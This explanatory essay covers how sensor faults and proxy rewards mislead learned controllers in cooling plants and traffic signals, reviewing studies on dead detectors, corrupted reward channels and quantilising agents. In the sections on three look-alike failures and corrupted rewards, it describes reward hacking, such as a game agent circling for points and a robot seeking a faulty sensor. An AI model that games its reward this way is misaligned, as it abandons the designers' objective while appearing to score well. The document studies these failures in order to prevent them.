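# When learned controllers mistake faults for signals, and how proxy measures part from the objective

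## What a learned controller sees and what it is scored on

A learned controller is a program that runs a system, such as a cooling plant, a set of traffic lights or a pool of servers, using a rule derived from data or trial and error. A fixed-rule controller, such as a thermostat, follows a rule that a person wrote. Both act on measurements, but a learned controller's training usually also relies on a score calculated from measurements. A fault, meaning a failure in the sensors, network, services or equipment around the controller, can therefore spoil both what the controller does and what it learns.

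In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind researchers Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) scored controllers of a simulated cooling plant by the formula 1/(W/α + 1), where W is the power the plant draws and α is a scaling constant, about 1,000 kilowatts for industrial chillers. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when W is zero. If the plant's power meter failed and reported zero from then on, a controller scored on that reading would get the maximum score, however much power the chillers drew and however warm the building got.

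### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, gets a number, called a reward, after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. At each time step t, the system is in a state s_t, which consists of everything about it that affects what happens next. The controller receives an observation o_t and picks an action a_t. The system then moves to a new state, and the controller gets a reward r_t. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training searches for a better policy.

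*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) applied this scheme to two real sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Each step lasted five minutes. The observation was 50 values chosen from 176 available, including temperatures, water flow rates and which machines were running. The action was a set of target values for the plant, plus commands to switch equipment on or off. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. In three-month trials, the learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the fixed-rule controllers it alternated with.

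One reward is a poor guide on its own, since an action can save energy now and cost more later. Training therefore aims at the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected G. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) interprets discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the process stops after each step, so the controller in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, that is 100 steps, or a little over eight hours. Instead of discounting, one can average reward over the whole run, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also covers. Luo and colleagues averaged power over a fixed look-ahead window, partly because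 facility managers found that easier to understand.

The reward is almost always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective, which is what the designer wants the system to achieve. People who run a building want its occupants comfortable at a low cost. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) turns that wish into

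$$r_t = -\omega\,\lambda_E\,P_t - (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T \sum_{i=1}^{8} c(T_{i,t})$$

where P_t is the power that heating and cooling draw, c(T) is the number of degrees by which a zone lies outside the band from 20 to 26 °C, ω sets the balance between energy and comfort, and the two λ are scaling constants. A fuller comfort index would include humidity and air speed, but the testbed had no sensors for the extra inputs. The available instruments had already shaped the proxy before anything broke.

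A controller can seldom observe the state of a real system directly, though introductory accounts often assume it can. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists wear on motors, build-up in pipes, and the condition of the sensors among the things that no instrument measures. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the state s stays hidden and the controller receives an observation x with probability O(x | s).

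A sensor's health is thus part of the hidden state. A zero from the power meter could mean that the plant is switched off or that it is at full load with a dead meter. A policy that uses only that reading has to treat the two cases alike. In principle, a controller could keep a probability for every possible state and act on those probabilities, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". Designers instead feed in several past observations at once or use a neural network with memory. Luo and colleagues note that they write "state" where they mean the observation, which is common in the field and makes it easy to forget that the two differ.

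### From the real state to the reward

A controller receives data about the real state through a chain of equipment, often a long one. *Health of California's Loop Detector System* (Rajagopal and Varaiya, 2007) traces one such chain on the state's freeways. A wire loop in the lane detects the vehicles above it. A card in a roadside cabinet turns the signal into 30-second averages of traffic volume and of occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle covers the loop. The cabinet's computer puts the averages in a packet with an identifying number, and a modem sends the packet by telephone line or wireless link to a processor at the traffic management centre. A copy goes to an archive, which looks up the number in a configuration table and discards the packet if the number is missing.

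Every loop should yield 2,880 samples a day, but on a typical day in 2005 only 60% of the network gave reliable measurements. No one could determine the cause from the samples. If none arrived, the cabinet might be down, a line might have failed, or the table might contain a mistake.

Engineers call such a stream of measurements, which a running system reports about itself, telemetry. A learned controller at the end of the chain uses the stored values twice:

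```
real state → sensor → network → stored value → observation → action → real state
                                      ↓
                                   reward → change to the policy
```

A fault does harm through the observation, which the controller uses to choose actions, and through the reward, which training uses to update the policy. A false observation leads the controller to pick an action suited to a state the system is not in. This can happen within one step, and while the policy stays fixed it ends soon after the fault does. When the reward is false, training pushes the policy the wrong way, and the effect comes later and can outlast the repair of the sensor. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day on all the data collected so far, so a false energy reading that passed their checks would have affected the next day's policy.

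A single faulty instrument can corrupt both what a learned controller observes and the reward it receives. In the simulated plant of Chervonyi and colleagues, the observation includes the power of compressors, pumps and fans, and total power determines the reward. A reward with a comfort term is also vulnerable to faults. In the formula with eight zones, a thermometer stuck at 23 °C contributes no penalty, even if the zone is at 31 °C.

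A false observation does not always lead to a bad outcome. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 zones for 30 days with a fixed-rule controller that boosts ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. He compared it with an ideal controller that reads the true concentration. With ordinary sensor errors, the two chose differently in 2.59% of decisions. With eight times the ordinary drift, they differed in 7.00%, yet comfort fell by less than 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and air quality and energy use hardly changed. The effects were small because air in a room changes slowly and needless boosts roughly balanced missed ones.

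That result depends a good deal on the set-up. The simulated drift had no preferred direction, and Saad Saoud warns that a lasting bias may do more damage. Faster systems also tolerate sensor faults less well. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two leading algorithms on simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole on a cart, with sensors that sometimes got stuck or dropped out. Both faults markedly lowered the final performance.

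### Faults as the controller receives them

A fault reaches the controller only through its effect on the data, so it makes sense to sort faults by that effect rather than by which part broke. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to testing forecasting programs. It corrupts the recorded history but leaves the physical process alone, and it groups faults by whether they affect the values, timing or availability of the data. A slightly finer division is useful for a controller.

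| Fault | What arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No value | A telephone line breaks and the traffic centre gets no packets from a cabinet. |
| Zero by default | A 0 that nobody measured | A detector card switches off and a busy lane looks empty. |
| Stuck | The same value over and over | A water thermometer shows 48 °F all through a heatwave. |
| Sudden jump | A change too fast for the real system | A loose cable adds 30 degrees to a reading for two minutes. |
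| Slow drift | An error that grows | A carbon dioxide sensor creeps upwards by a few parts per million a day. |
| Constant bias | The same error every time | A thermometer next to a warm pipe reads two degrees high. |
| Delay | A true value that is out of date | At 10:10 a signal controller receives the queue length from 10:00. |

A missing value is easy to notice, but most other faults produce a number that could be true. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart homes, separates sensors that shut down from sensors that keep running but report wrong data, and notes that a stuck value may lie well within the normal range. The categories also overlap. According to *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), a constant bias can be the result of an earlier drift.

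Delay differs from the other faults because every reading may be correct but arrive late. According to *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of faults in computer-controlled physical systems, control based on outdated information can make a system unstable. Actions can also be delayed, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes late observations from actions that take effect late.

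Luo and colleagues found many of these problems at their sites, including missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps and stuck sensors. They also found sensors whose units differed from those in the plant's written limits, a scale error that replacing the sensors would not fix. They detected drift by comparing two thermometers. When a single chiller runs, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the common pipe it feeds, but the two readings diverged over time. Recalibration then made the readings jump, which would have looked much like a new fault to a controller trained on the drifted values.

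The software between a sensor and the controller can turn one kind of fault into another, so programmers partly decide how a fault appears to the controller. According to Schneider Electric's support page *Sometimes I see Zero consumption for my energy meters*, the company's monitoring software plots consumption as the difference between successive meter readings. A meter that repeats its last reading therefore shows up as zero use, so the meter in the opening example need not be dead. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues often saw sensors drop out and a default value reach the controller instead. Luo and colleagues filled short gaps from recent readings, a form of imputation (replacing a missing measurement with an estimate) that puts an old value in place of a missing one. Saad Saoud's simulation does not replace missing readings with zeros, and the basic controller repeats its previous action until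 a reading arrives.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the people in a building complain of the heat while the records show the cooling controller scoring very well. This could have happened in at least three different ways.

The controller may be acting on a false reading. For example, if a thermometer in the water pipe sticks at a cold value, the controller turns the chillers down, which would be correct if the water were cold. A thermostat with a hand-written rule would make the same mistake, so optimisation is not the cause.

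The controller may instead have learned from a false score. If the power meter wrongly read zero for a week, training would have given a very high score to whatever the controller did that week and shifted the policy towards it. This is a corrupted reward, meaning that the recorded reward differs from what the designer's formula would give for the real state. Optimisation plays a part because training turns the measurement error into a lasting change in behaviour, but it need not have led the controller to the error.

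*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The observed reward is r̂ = C_s(ṙ), where ṙ is the true reward and C_s is the corruption in state s. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1, but it leaves the reward unchanged wherever the sensor works correctly. Since the robot can choose to stand in the shower, a method that maximises r̂ will tend to put it there.

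The remaining possibility is that every instrument works but the score is badly chosen. In the simplest task that Chervonyi and colleagues set, the controller decides how many chillers to run, and temperature plays no part. The best policy is to run none, and all three algorithms they tried learned it quickly. They intended this as a warm-up, but the same reward would be disastrous in an occupied building. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing game, reported by Amodei and Clark in 2016, in which the program circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. Optimisation causes the harm in such cases, and researchers call it reward hacking when a controller's own pursuit of the reward leads it away from the objective. The shower robot is also an example, though a broken sensor contributed.

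Everitt and colleagues group the boat and the shower together because in both the observed reward differs from what the designers intended. That is reasonable for their theory, which concerns what any learner can achieve when its reward may be wrong, but the two are better kept separate for someone repairing a plant. If the building were given perfect sensors, the controller that acted on wrong water temperatures would recover almost at once. The one trained on a dead meter would continue to control badly until it had been retrained on enough clean data, and the one that learned to run no chillers would still run none.

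## How a broken sensor leads to a wrong action

Once training ends and the policy is fixed, a sensor fault can do harm only by changing what the policy observes. The policy acts on a false observation just as it would on a true one. The damage depends on what the policy learned to do with the value it receives and on how the system responds to a wrong action. Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated traffic lights.

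### When "no data" looks like "no demand"

Software often stores a zero when it receives nothing from a traffic detector. An empty lane also produces a zero, so a simple check that would catch an impossible value such as −1 would miss the failure. If every detector works during training, every zero comes from an empty lane, and the policy learns that such lanes need no green light. When a detector later fails, the policy receives a zero and withholds the green light, even if cars are waiting.

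Dead detectors are common. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study by Hutchins, Ihler and Smyth of 2,263 freeway loop detectors. A quarter of them reported no data, and the rest were missing 29% of their measurements on average.

*HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several controllers that use one shared neural network for junctions of different shapes. At a T-junction, the software enters zeros for the missing arm. Lanes with failed detectors also read zero in the experiments, so the network gets the same number for a missing road, an empty lane and a dead detector.

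Bayes' rule gives the chance that a zero comes from a dead detector. Suppose that a fraction p of detectors are dead and always read zero, and that a lane is truly empty a fraction e of the time. Then

$$P(\text{dead} \mid 0) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e}$$

If 5% of detectors are dead (p = 5%), about 10% of zeros come from dead detectors at night, when lanes are empty half the time. In the rush hour, when lanes are empty 2% of the time, 72% of zeros come from dead detectors. A policy trained only with perfect detectors acts as if p = 0 and treats every zero as an empty lane. The time of day and the readings from neighbouring lanes would help distinguish dead detectors from empty lanes, but the policy was never rewarded in training for using them that way.

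### A junction worked by hand

Suppose 12 cars are waiting on the northern approach to a junction and 3 on the eastern approach. Every 10 seconds, a controller gives the green light to the approach with the longer queue. A learned policy would be more complicated, but a sensible one would make the same choice here. With working detectors, the controller receives (12, 3) and gives the green light to the north. If the northern detector is dead and reads 0, the controller receives (0, 3) and gives the green light to the 3 cars in the east.

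Suppose that in 10 seconds a green light lets up to five cars through, while two more cars arrive in the north and one in the east. If both readings are zero, the light doesn't change.

| Time | Sound detectors: true queues (north, east) | Next green | Dead northern detector: true queues | Readings | Next green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12, 3 | North | 12, 3 | 0, 3 | East |
| 10 s | 9, 4 | North | 14, 0 | 0, 0 | East |
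| 20 s | 6, 5 | North | 16, 0 | 0, 0 | East |
| 30 s | 3, 6 | East | 18, 0 | 0, 0 | East |

After five minutes 72 cars are waiting in the north, and the controller still receives a zero, as it will however long the queue grows. With a working detector, the reading would rise with the queue until the controller gave it a green light, so most mistakes would correct themselves.

*Transit-MP* (2025), a paper on signals that rely on position reports from connected vehicles, calls this queue starvation. A traffic movement is starved if it never gets another green light after some time when cars are waiting. In that setting, a queue can go unseen even if every detector is working, because none of the cars in it sends reports.

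Smaller errors may have no effect. If the northern detector missed half the cars, it would report 6, which is still more than 3, and the north would still get the green light. The detector would have to miss more than nine of the twelve cars to change the decision. A dead detector misses every car, so its error equals the true queue and is largest where traffic is heaviest.

*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) includes a test in which detectors on 30% of lanes undercounted vehicles. Average delay under a queue-based rule rose from about 193.5 seconds when they missed 10% of vehicles to 220.5 seconds when they missed 50%, an increase of 14%. Delay rises much more when whole approaches read zero.

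### An early test with failing detectors

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) ran one of the first tests of this kind on deep neural network controllers. They simulated a single four-way junction with four lanes on each arm, using morning traffic volumes from a real junction with the same layout. Every 10 seconds the controller chose a phase, which is a set of movements that get a green light together. Training lasted up to 80 simulated mornings of four hours each, and they repeated each experiment 10 times.

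A failed detector read zero. At each time step, a working detector had a 1% chance of failing and a failed one had a 5% chance of recovering, so each was down about 16% of the time, in outages that averaged 20 steps. In another scenario, both chances were ten times smaller, so detectors were down for the same share of the time but each outage lasted ten times longer on average. Rodrigues and Azevedo also tried setting one input to zero for two hours in the middle of each morning.

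They built three protections into the controller. The simplest is that it does not receive every lane's queue. For each phase p it receives only the longest one,

$$s_p = \max_{l \in L_p} q_l$$

where L_p is the set of lanes that the phase serves and q_l is the queue in lane l. If the queues are 7, 5 and 4, losing the detector that should read 4 changes nothing, and losing the one that should read 7 lowers the input only to 5. The input falls to zero only if all the detectors fail. The maximum gives no such protection against a detector that sticks at a high value, since that value would win every time.

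The controller also receives the time since each phase last had a green light, which does not depend on detectors. In the junction worked by hand, a timer for the north would have been the only input that showed anything wrong.

The remaining protection is dropout, a standard technique that disconnects randomly chosen units of a neural network during training. This keeps the network from depending too heavily on any one unit and makes it draw on several combinations of inputs. Rodrigues and Azevedo argue that a failed detector matters less to such a network. They describe the danger as an input that the controller has probably never seen before, which is slightly different from the zero-default error. Both descriptions can be true, because a controller that is familiar with a zero in one lane may not have seen one beside long queues in all the others. A neural network's response to an unfamiliar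 combination is hard to predict.

Without faults, mean travel time was 202 seconds under the learned controller, 341 seconds with fixed timings, and 300 seconds under an actuated controller, which uses hand-written rules to adjust its green times to detector signals. The table gives the learned controller's travel times with faults, in seconds, first without dropout and then with it.

| What fails | Short bursts | Long bursts | One input, for two hours |
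|---|---|---|---|
| Single lanes | 315 / 222 | 259 / 233 | 223 / 215 |
| All the lanes of a phase | 355 / 286 | 437 / 281 | 241 / 234 |

Losing all the lanes of a phase was worse than losing single lanes in every comparison, as one would expect from the maximum. Dropout helped every time, most in the worst case, where it cut travel time from 437 to 281 seconds. The effect of burst length is less clear. Without dropout, long bursts did much more harm than short ones when the controller lost whole phases, but less harm when it lost single lanes.

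Rodrigues and Azevedo's results only partly support their conclusion that their approach significantly outperforms fixed-time and actuated controllers with perfect data in all these scenarios. Three of the six versions without dropout, at 315, 355 and 437 seconds, were slower than actuated control, and two of those were also slower than fixed timings. All six versions with dropout beat actuated control on average, but the margin was only 14 to 20 seconds when whole phases failed in bursts, and the learned controller's standard deviation in the long bursts was 31 seconds. The experiment did not compare the two controllers under the same faults, because the actuated controller's detectors worked throughout.

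It is also unclear how much of the extra travel time came from wrong actions alone. The controllers in the table were trained with faults, and their reward was based on changes in the same longest queues that they observed. Rodrigues and Azevedo do not make clear whether the false zeros were also used to calculate that reward. If they were, some of these controllers performed badly because they had learned from false rewards. The closest to a clean test of a fixed policy used a controller that was trained without faults and then exposed to the short bursts of faults. A graph of the results shows erratic and sometimes extremely long travel times.

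### Scattered failures and shared ones

Researchers were slow to follow this up. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data* (2023) covers junctions that have no detectors, and estimates the missing readings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports delays 11% to 31% lower than under optimised actuated control, but leaves sensor failures to future work. Three other papers from 2026 test dead detectors, and their results appear to disagree.

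Al Rafi and colleagues trained two kinds of learned controller with perfect detectors, then kept the policies fixed and tested them with faulty detectors on ten simulated road networks, based on five places in the United States, Germany and China. Each lane's detector failed with a probability of 5%, 20%, 50% or 70%, and a failed detector read zero for the whole simulated hour. Travel times rose less than one might expect. Failed detectors had a smaller median effect than the other two problems tested, random noise and detectors that covered only a short stretch of road. For all three problems, the largest losses tended to be on congested networks. These results probably overstate how well the controllers perform, because for each case the researchers averaged only the five best of up to 100 evaluations, a rule they call "deliberately generous". They also used a single random seed.

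Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, found much larger losses. Each junction in their simulations had four sensors, one for each direction. They set the readings to zero for either the western sensor alone or both the western and eastern sensors, and did not change the rewards or training data. They tested two learned controllers, MPLight and CoLight, and a hand-written pressure rule, which gives the green light to the movements with the greatest difference between the queues before and after the junction. The table shows average travel times in seconds, first with one sensor lost and then with two.

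| Traffic data | Fixed timing | Pressure rule | MPLight | CoLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 352 / 1,060 | 552 / 1,046 | 343 / 699 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 323 / 1,210 | 491 / 1,083 | 278 / 683 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 341 / 1,110 | 403 / 1,061 | 324 / 628 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 530 / 1,187 | 479 / 868 | 418 / 625 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 410 / 783 | 374 / 634 | 348 / 499 |

With one sensor lost, CoLight beat fixed timing on every data set, the pressure rule on three, and MPLight on two. With two lost, all three controllers were slower on every data set than fixed timing, which is unaffected because it reads no detectors. The pressure rule, which is hand-written, was the slowest each time, so the vulnerability to false zeros does not come from learning.

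The jump between losing one sensor and losing two probably comes from the way signals group traffic. One green phase often serves opposite approaches. If only the western sensor is dead, cars queueing in the east still trigger a green light, and western traffic moves with them. If both are dead, no reading triggers that phase.

The same reasoning may explain much of the gap between these losses and the milder ones that Al Rafi and colleagues found. Al Rafi and colleagues drew failures independently for each lane. If a phase serves four lanes and each detector has a 20% chance of being dead, the chance that all four are dead is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Li and colleagues removed detection from whole approaches at once. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the controllers and road networks also differed, but it fits what Rodrigues and Azevedo saw when they compared single lanes with whole phases.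 Real faults often come in groups. In the Californian system, one dead roadside cabinet or telephone line cuts off data from every loop connected to it.

Li and colleagues then replaced the zeros with estimates based on the surviving sensors and recent history, without changing the controllers. With two sensors lost, travel time under the pressure rule on the third Jinan data set fell from 1,110 to 371 seconds, slightly better than fixed timing. Most of the harm in that case came from the zeros, since the surviving data were enough for good control. On the second data set, though, travel time fell only from 1,210 to 912 seconds.

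Hu and colleagues trained their controllers with dead lanes, choosing a new random set for each simulated hour. They defined the reward by the true queues, so false readings could affect training only through the observation. On a network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou with heavy traffic, fixed timing gave an average travel time of 333 seconds. Their own system, HALight, has neighbouring junctions exchange messages. Its average was 304 seconds with no dead lanes and 314 with 40% dead. A controller that shared one network across all junctions also started at 304 seconds, but rose to 360 with 20% dead and 384 with 30%. At 40% its training did not converge. Another design, HAPPO-RNN, went from 305 to 363 seconds with only 10% dead. All of these controllers had some memory of past observations and had trained with dead lanes, but that did not guarantee that they would outperform fixed timing.

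In one of their results, HAPPO-RNN did better with more lanes missing. On a smaller network with moderate traffic, it took 250 seconds when 10% of lanes were missing but only 194 when 40% were. The spread at 10% was 130 seconds, so a few gridlocked hours may account for the difference. Another possible reason follows from Bayes' rule. If faults are rare in training, most zeros are true and a policy gains by treating them as real, so the occasional false one does more harm. The policy learns to discount zeros if faults are common. This explanation is still a guess, because the larger network showed no such pattern in heavy traffic.

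### Wrong decisions and bad outcomes

A decision error occurs when a controller chooses a different action from the one it would have chosen with the true reading. An outcome error is the resulting change in what the designer cares about, such as travel time or comfort. The traffic papers measure outcomes. Saad Saoud measured both in the simulated building, where the decision mismatch rate is the share of T decisions in which the controller's action a_t differs from the action a*_t of an ideal controller that reads the true carbon dioxide level:

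$$\text{DMR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[a_t \neq a^*_t]$$

Heavy drift raised this rate far more than it changed outcomes, even though ventilation substantially affected comfort in the simulated building. Comfort averaged 73.3 points out of 100 with no boosts, compared with 84.3 under the ideal controller.

Each wrong decision did little harm because carbon dioxide moves only gradually, with a time constant of 45 minutes, toward the level set by the current ventilation and occupancy. After d minutes of the wrong setting, it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−d/45) of the distance to the wrong level. That is 28% after one 15-minute decision, 74% after an hour and 93% after two. The error then barely grows, because the air has nearly reached that level. A traffic queue that gets too little green time, by contrast, keeps growing as cars arrive until the road is full, and it can then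 block the junction behind it.

The effect of an error also depends on how close the true value is to a threshold. Saad Saoud's controller boosts ventilation at 1,000 parts per million, so a reading that is 30 too high changes the action when the true value is 985 but not when it is 700. Near the threshold, though, a wrong action is often only slightly early or late. A dead traffic detector is more dangerous because its error is large enough to push the reading across almost any threshold, and the action it suppresses may be urgently needed.

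Cleaning up the readings can add decision errors. Saad Saoud tried replacing each reading with the median of the last three valid ones, which removes isolated spikes. With ordinary sensor errors, mismatch rose from 2.59% to 6.31%. If successive readings are 940, 980 and 1,020, the latest is high enough to trigger a boost, but the median is 980, so the boost starts at least one step late. The same lag keeps the boost on too long when the air clears. With four times the ordinary drift and 20% of readings missing, mismatch was 7.37% with the filter and 5.27% without it in a matched comparison. Comfort fell by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points relative to the ideal controller. The same lag could do more harm in a faster system, and late measurements are a serious problem in computing services for much the same reason.

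How a controller handles missing readings can determine whether a fault matters. Saad Saoud's basic controller repeats its last action when a reading is missing, and losing 20% of readings raised mismatch only to 3.89%. However, each reading went missing independently, so gaps averaged 1.25 readings, or about 19 minutes. Repeating the last action is sensible for that long, but at a junction with a permanently dead detector, it could leave the light green in one direction indefinitely.

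Replacing an input with zero does little harm if the policy hardly uses that input. Hu and colleagues replaced up to half of the messages between junctions with zeros, in heavy traffic and with data from 40% of lanes already missing. Average travel time under HALight changed by less than about 0.6 seconds.

The length of a fault matters most when its errors are all in the same direction. In Saad Saoud's simulation, the sensor drifted both up and down, so wrong boosts could offset missed ones. A sensor that always read 200 parts per million too low would delay every boost until the true level reached 1,200, with no early boosts to compensate. The simulation did not cover that case. A detector stuck at zero is also biased in one direction, because it can miss a queue but cannot report one that isn't there.

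## How faults distort what the controller learns

Training changes a policy by comparing the rewards that follow different actions, so a false reward does lasting harm when it makes a worse action look better. The cooling-plant score of Chervonyi and colleagues, 1/(W/α + 1), reaches its maximum of 1 when the power reading W is zero, even if that reading is false. If α is 1,000 kilowatts, a plant that draws 1,000 kilowatts scores 0.50, and a 10% cut in power raises that to 0.526. A meter that wrongly reads zero in one step out of 19 raises the average score by the same amount without saving any energy.

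The scaling constant α affects how much reward a false zero adds. Chervonyi and colleagues chose α so that the score changes gradually between 10 and 3,000 kilowatts. With α = 1, the same plant would score about 0.001, and one false zero would add as much reward as a thousand correctly measured steps.

### A meter that fails more often after one action

Suppose a controller has two possible actions, and its reward is minus the energy used, on a scale where 0 means none. Action A scores −0.60. Action B truly scores −0.75, but it starts a large compressor, and the electrical jolt knocks out the power meter 30% of the time. The software then records 0. The recorded average for B is

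$$0.7 \times (-0.75) + 0.3 \times 0 = -0.525$$

This is better than −0.60, so training favours the action that uses 25% more energy. B scores higher than A if the meter fails after more than 20% of B's uses.

If the meter fails equally often after both actions, the result is different. Let p_a be the chance that it fails after action a, r(a) the true reward, and c the value that the software records instead. The recorded average is

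$$\bar r(a) = (1-p_a)\,r(a) + p_a\,c$$

When p_a is the same for every action, all the averages shrink by the same factor and shift by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. With a 30% failure rate after both actions, A averages −0.42 and B −0.525, so A still ranks higher. The faults do slow learning, because the gap between the actions falls from 0.15 to 0.105 and the zeros add variance. If the rewards were otherwise exact, one trial of each action would be enough to rank them without dropouts. With dropouts, it takes about 70 trials of each before the gap is twice its standard error.

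Faults are therefore dangerous when they depend, even indirectly, on what the controller does. A meter that fails in hot weather affects A and B alike, since the controller cannot change the weather. But if the meter overheats in the plant room, an action that warms the room will make the meter fail more often.

The direction of the error depends on which missing value the software replaces. If the cooling plant's software stores a 0 for the missing reward instead of the missing power reading, it records the worst score the formula allows. Training would then steer the controller away from any action that trips the meter, even if that action were the best one available.

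### Why more data does not help

Repeating action B a million times would only make the estimate of −0.525 more precise. The records would fit equally well whether the meter sometimes fails or B sometimes uses no power. Everitt and colleagues studied the general problem. Their model is an ordinary decision process with a set of states S and true rewards between 0 and 1, plus the corruption function from the shower example, which can alter the reward in each state. The meter example fits this model if "after B with a dead meter" counts as a separate state.

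They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy π collects over t steps than the best policy for that environment. Because the learner does not know which environment it is in, they take the worst case over a class M of possible environments:

$$\text{Reg}(M,\pi,t) = \max_{\mu \in M}\,\max_{\pi'}\left[\dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi)\right]$$

Here Ġ_t is the expected total of true rewards. They prove an impossibility theorem: if M allows every true reward function and every corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof depends on this very broad assumption, under which observed rewards carry no information about true ones. For example, if the shower robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

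Real designers know more than that, so Everitt and colleagues narrowed the class of environments. They assumed that some states are certainly free of corruption and that at most q of the others are corrupt. To make the environment easy, they also assumed that the learner can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are plentiful. Even so, they proved that in some classes of environments two idealised learners have an average regret per step of 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. For 25 states that is 0.96 out of a possible 1.

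One of those learners maximises the observed reward. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. It also fails, because nothing in its data distinguishes corrupt states from sound ones. It seeks whichever observed value best indicates a high true reward, and that value may occur in a corrupt state.

The underlying problem is that a learner observes a state's reward only from that state, where the same corruption always applies. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which a learner in one state can receive information about another state's reward. Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt, and from each state the learner observes rewards of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These observations must be right, because any other true rewards would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary learner observes the 0 only from the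 first state and the 1 only from the second, so the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).

In general, the careful learner's average regret falls to zero if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, so that a majority of the observations are correct. Occasional human evaluations made under safe conditions can meet this requirement, but watching an expert act often doesn't, because an expert's choice gives information only about states within easy reach. For the cooling plant, an electricity bill based on a separate meter would provide some decoupled feedback, though each bill would cover a month of actions.

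Where no such feedback exists, randomising can limit the damage. A quantilising agent explores every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If corrupt states are rare and good ones common, it will probably pick a good one. With δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and under the assumption about plentiful high rewards, average regret is at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

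If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this comes to about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1, while one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. They ran each method 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, took a random action 10% of the time. The softmax version chose every action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely.

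| Method | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Anyone who monitored only the observed reward would have rated Q-learning as highly as quantilising. Randomness alone is not enough, since softmax's random steps still led back to the corrupt tile. Quantilising is also risky. The standard deviations of its true rewards, 0.32 to 0.39, are what one would expect if each run ended up on either a goal tile or the corrupt one, with 15% to 26% of runs on the corrupt one. That risk may be acceptable across many simulated runs, but less so for a single building.

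### False positives and false negatives

Many tasks have only two rewards, one for success and one for failure. A false positive then rewards a failure, and a false negative withholds the reward for a success. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the effects of these errors in a simulated task where a robot arm moves its tip to a target in 3D space. The true reward was positive when the tip was within a set distance of the target. In one condition they flipped negative rewards to positive with a fixed probability, and in the other they flipped positive rewards to negative. Both conditions used the same algorithm and two random seeds. The controller learned the task even with a very large false negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose.

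Their explanation is that a false positive makes the arm more likely to return to a place that is not the target, whereas after a false negative it can still learn from other successes. This is clearly right for a fault tied to a particular place. But the flips in this experiment were random, so on average every wrong place gained the same bonus, as with equal meter dropouts.

Part of the asymmetry between false positives and false negatives may come from the rarity of success. Suppose the tip is at the target in 2% of steps. With a false positive rate of 10%, another 9.8% of steps receive a false reward, so about five in six rewards are false. A false negative rate of 10% removes the reward from only 0.2% of steps. Both kinds of error preserve the ranking of the actions, but false positives add far more noise, which makes the ranking harder to learn.

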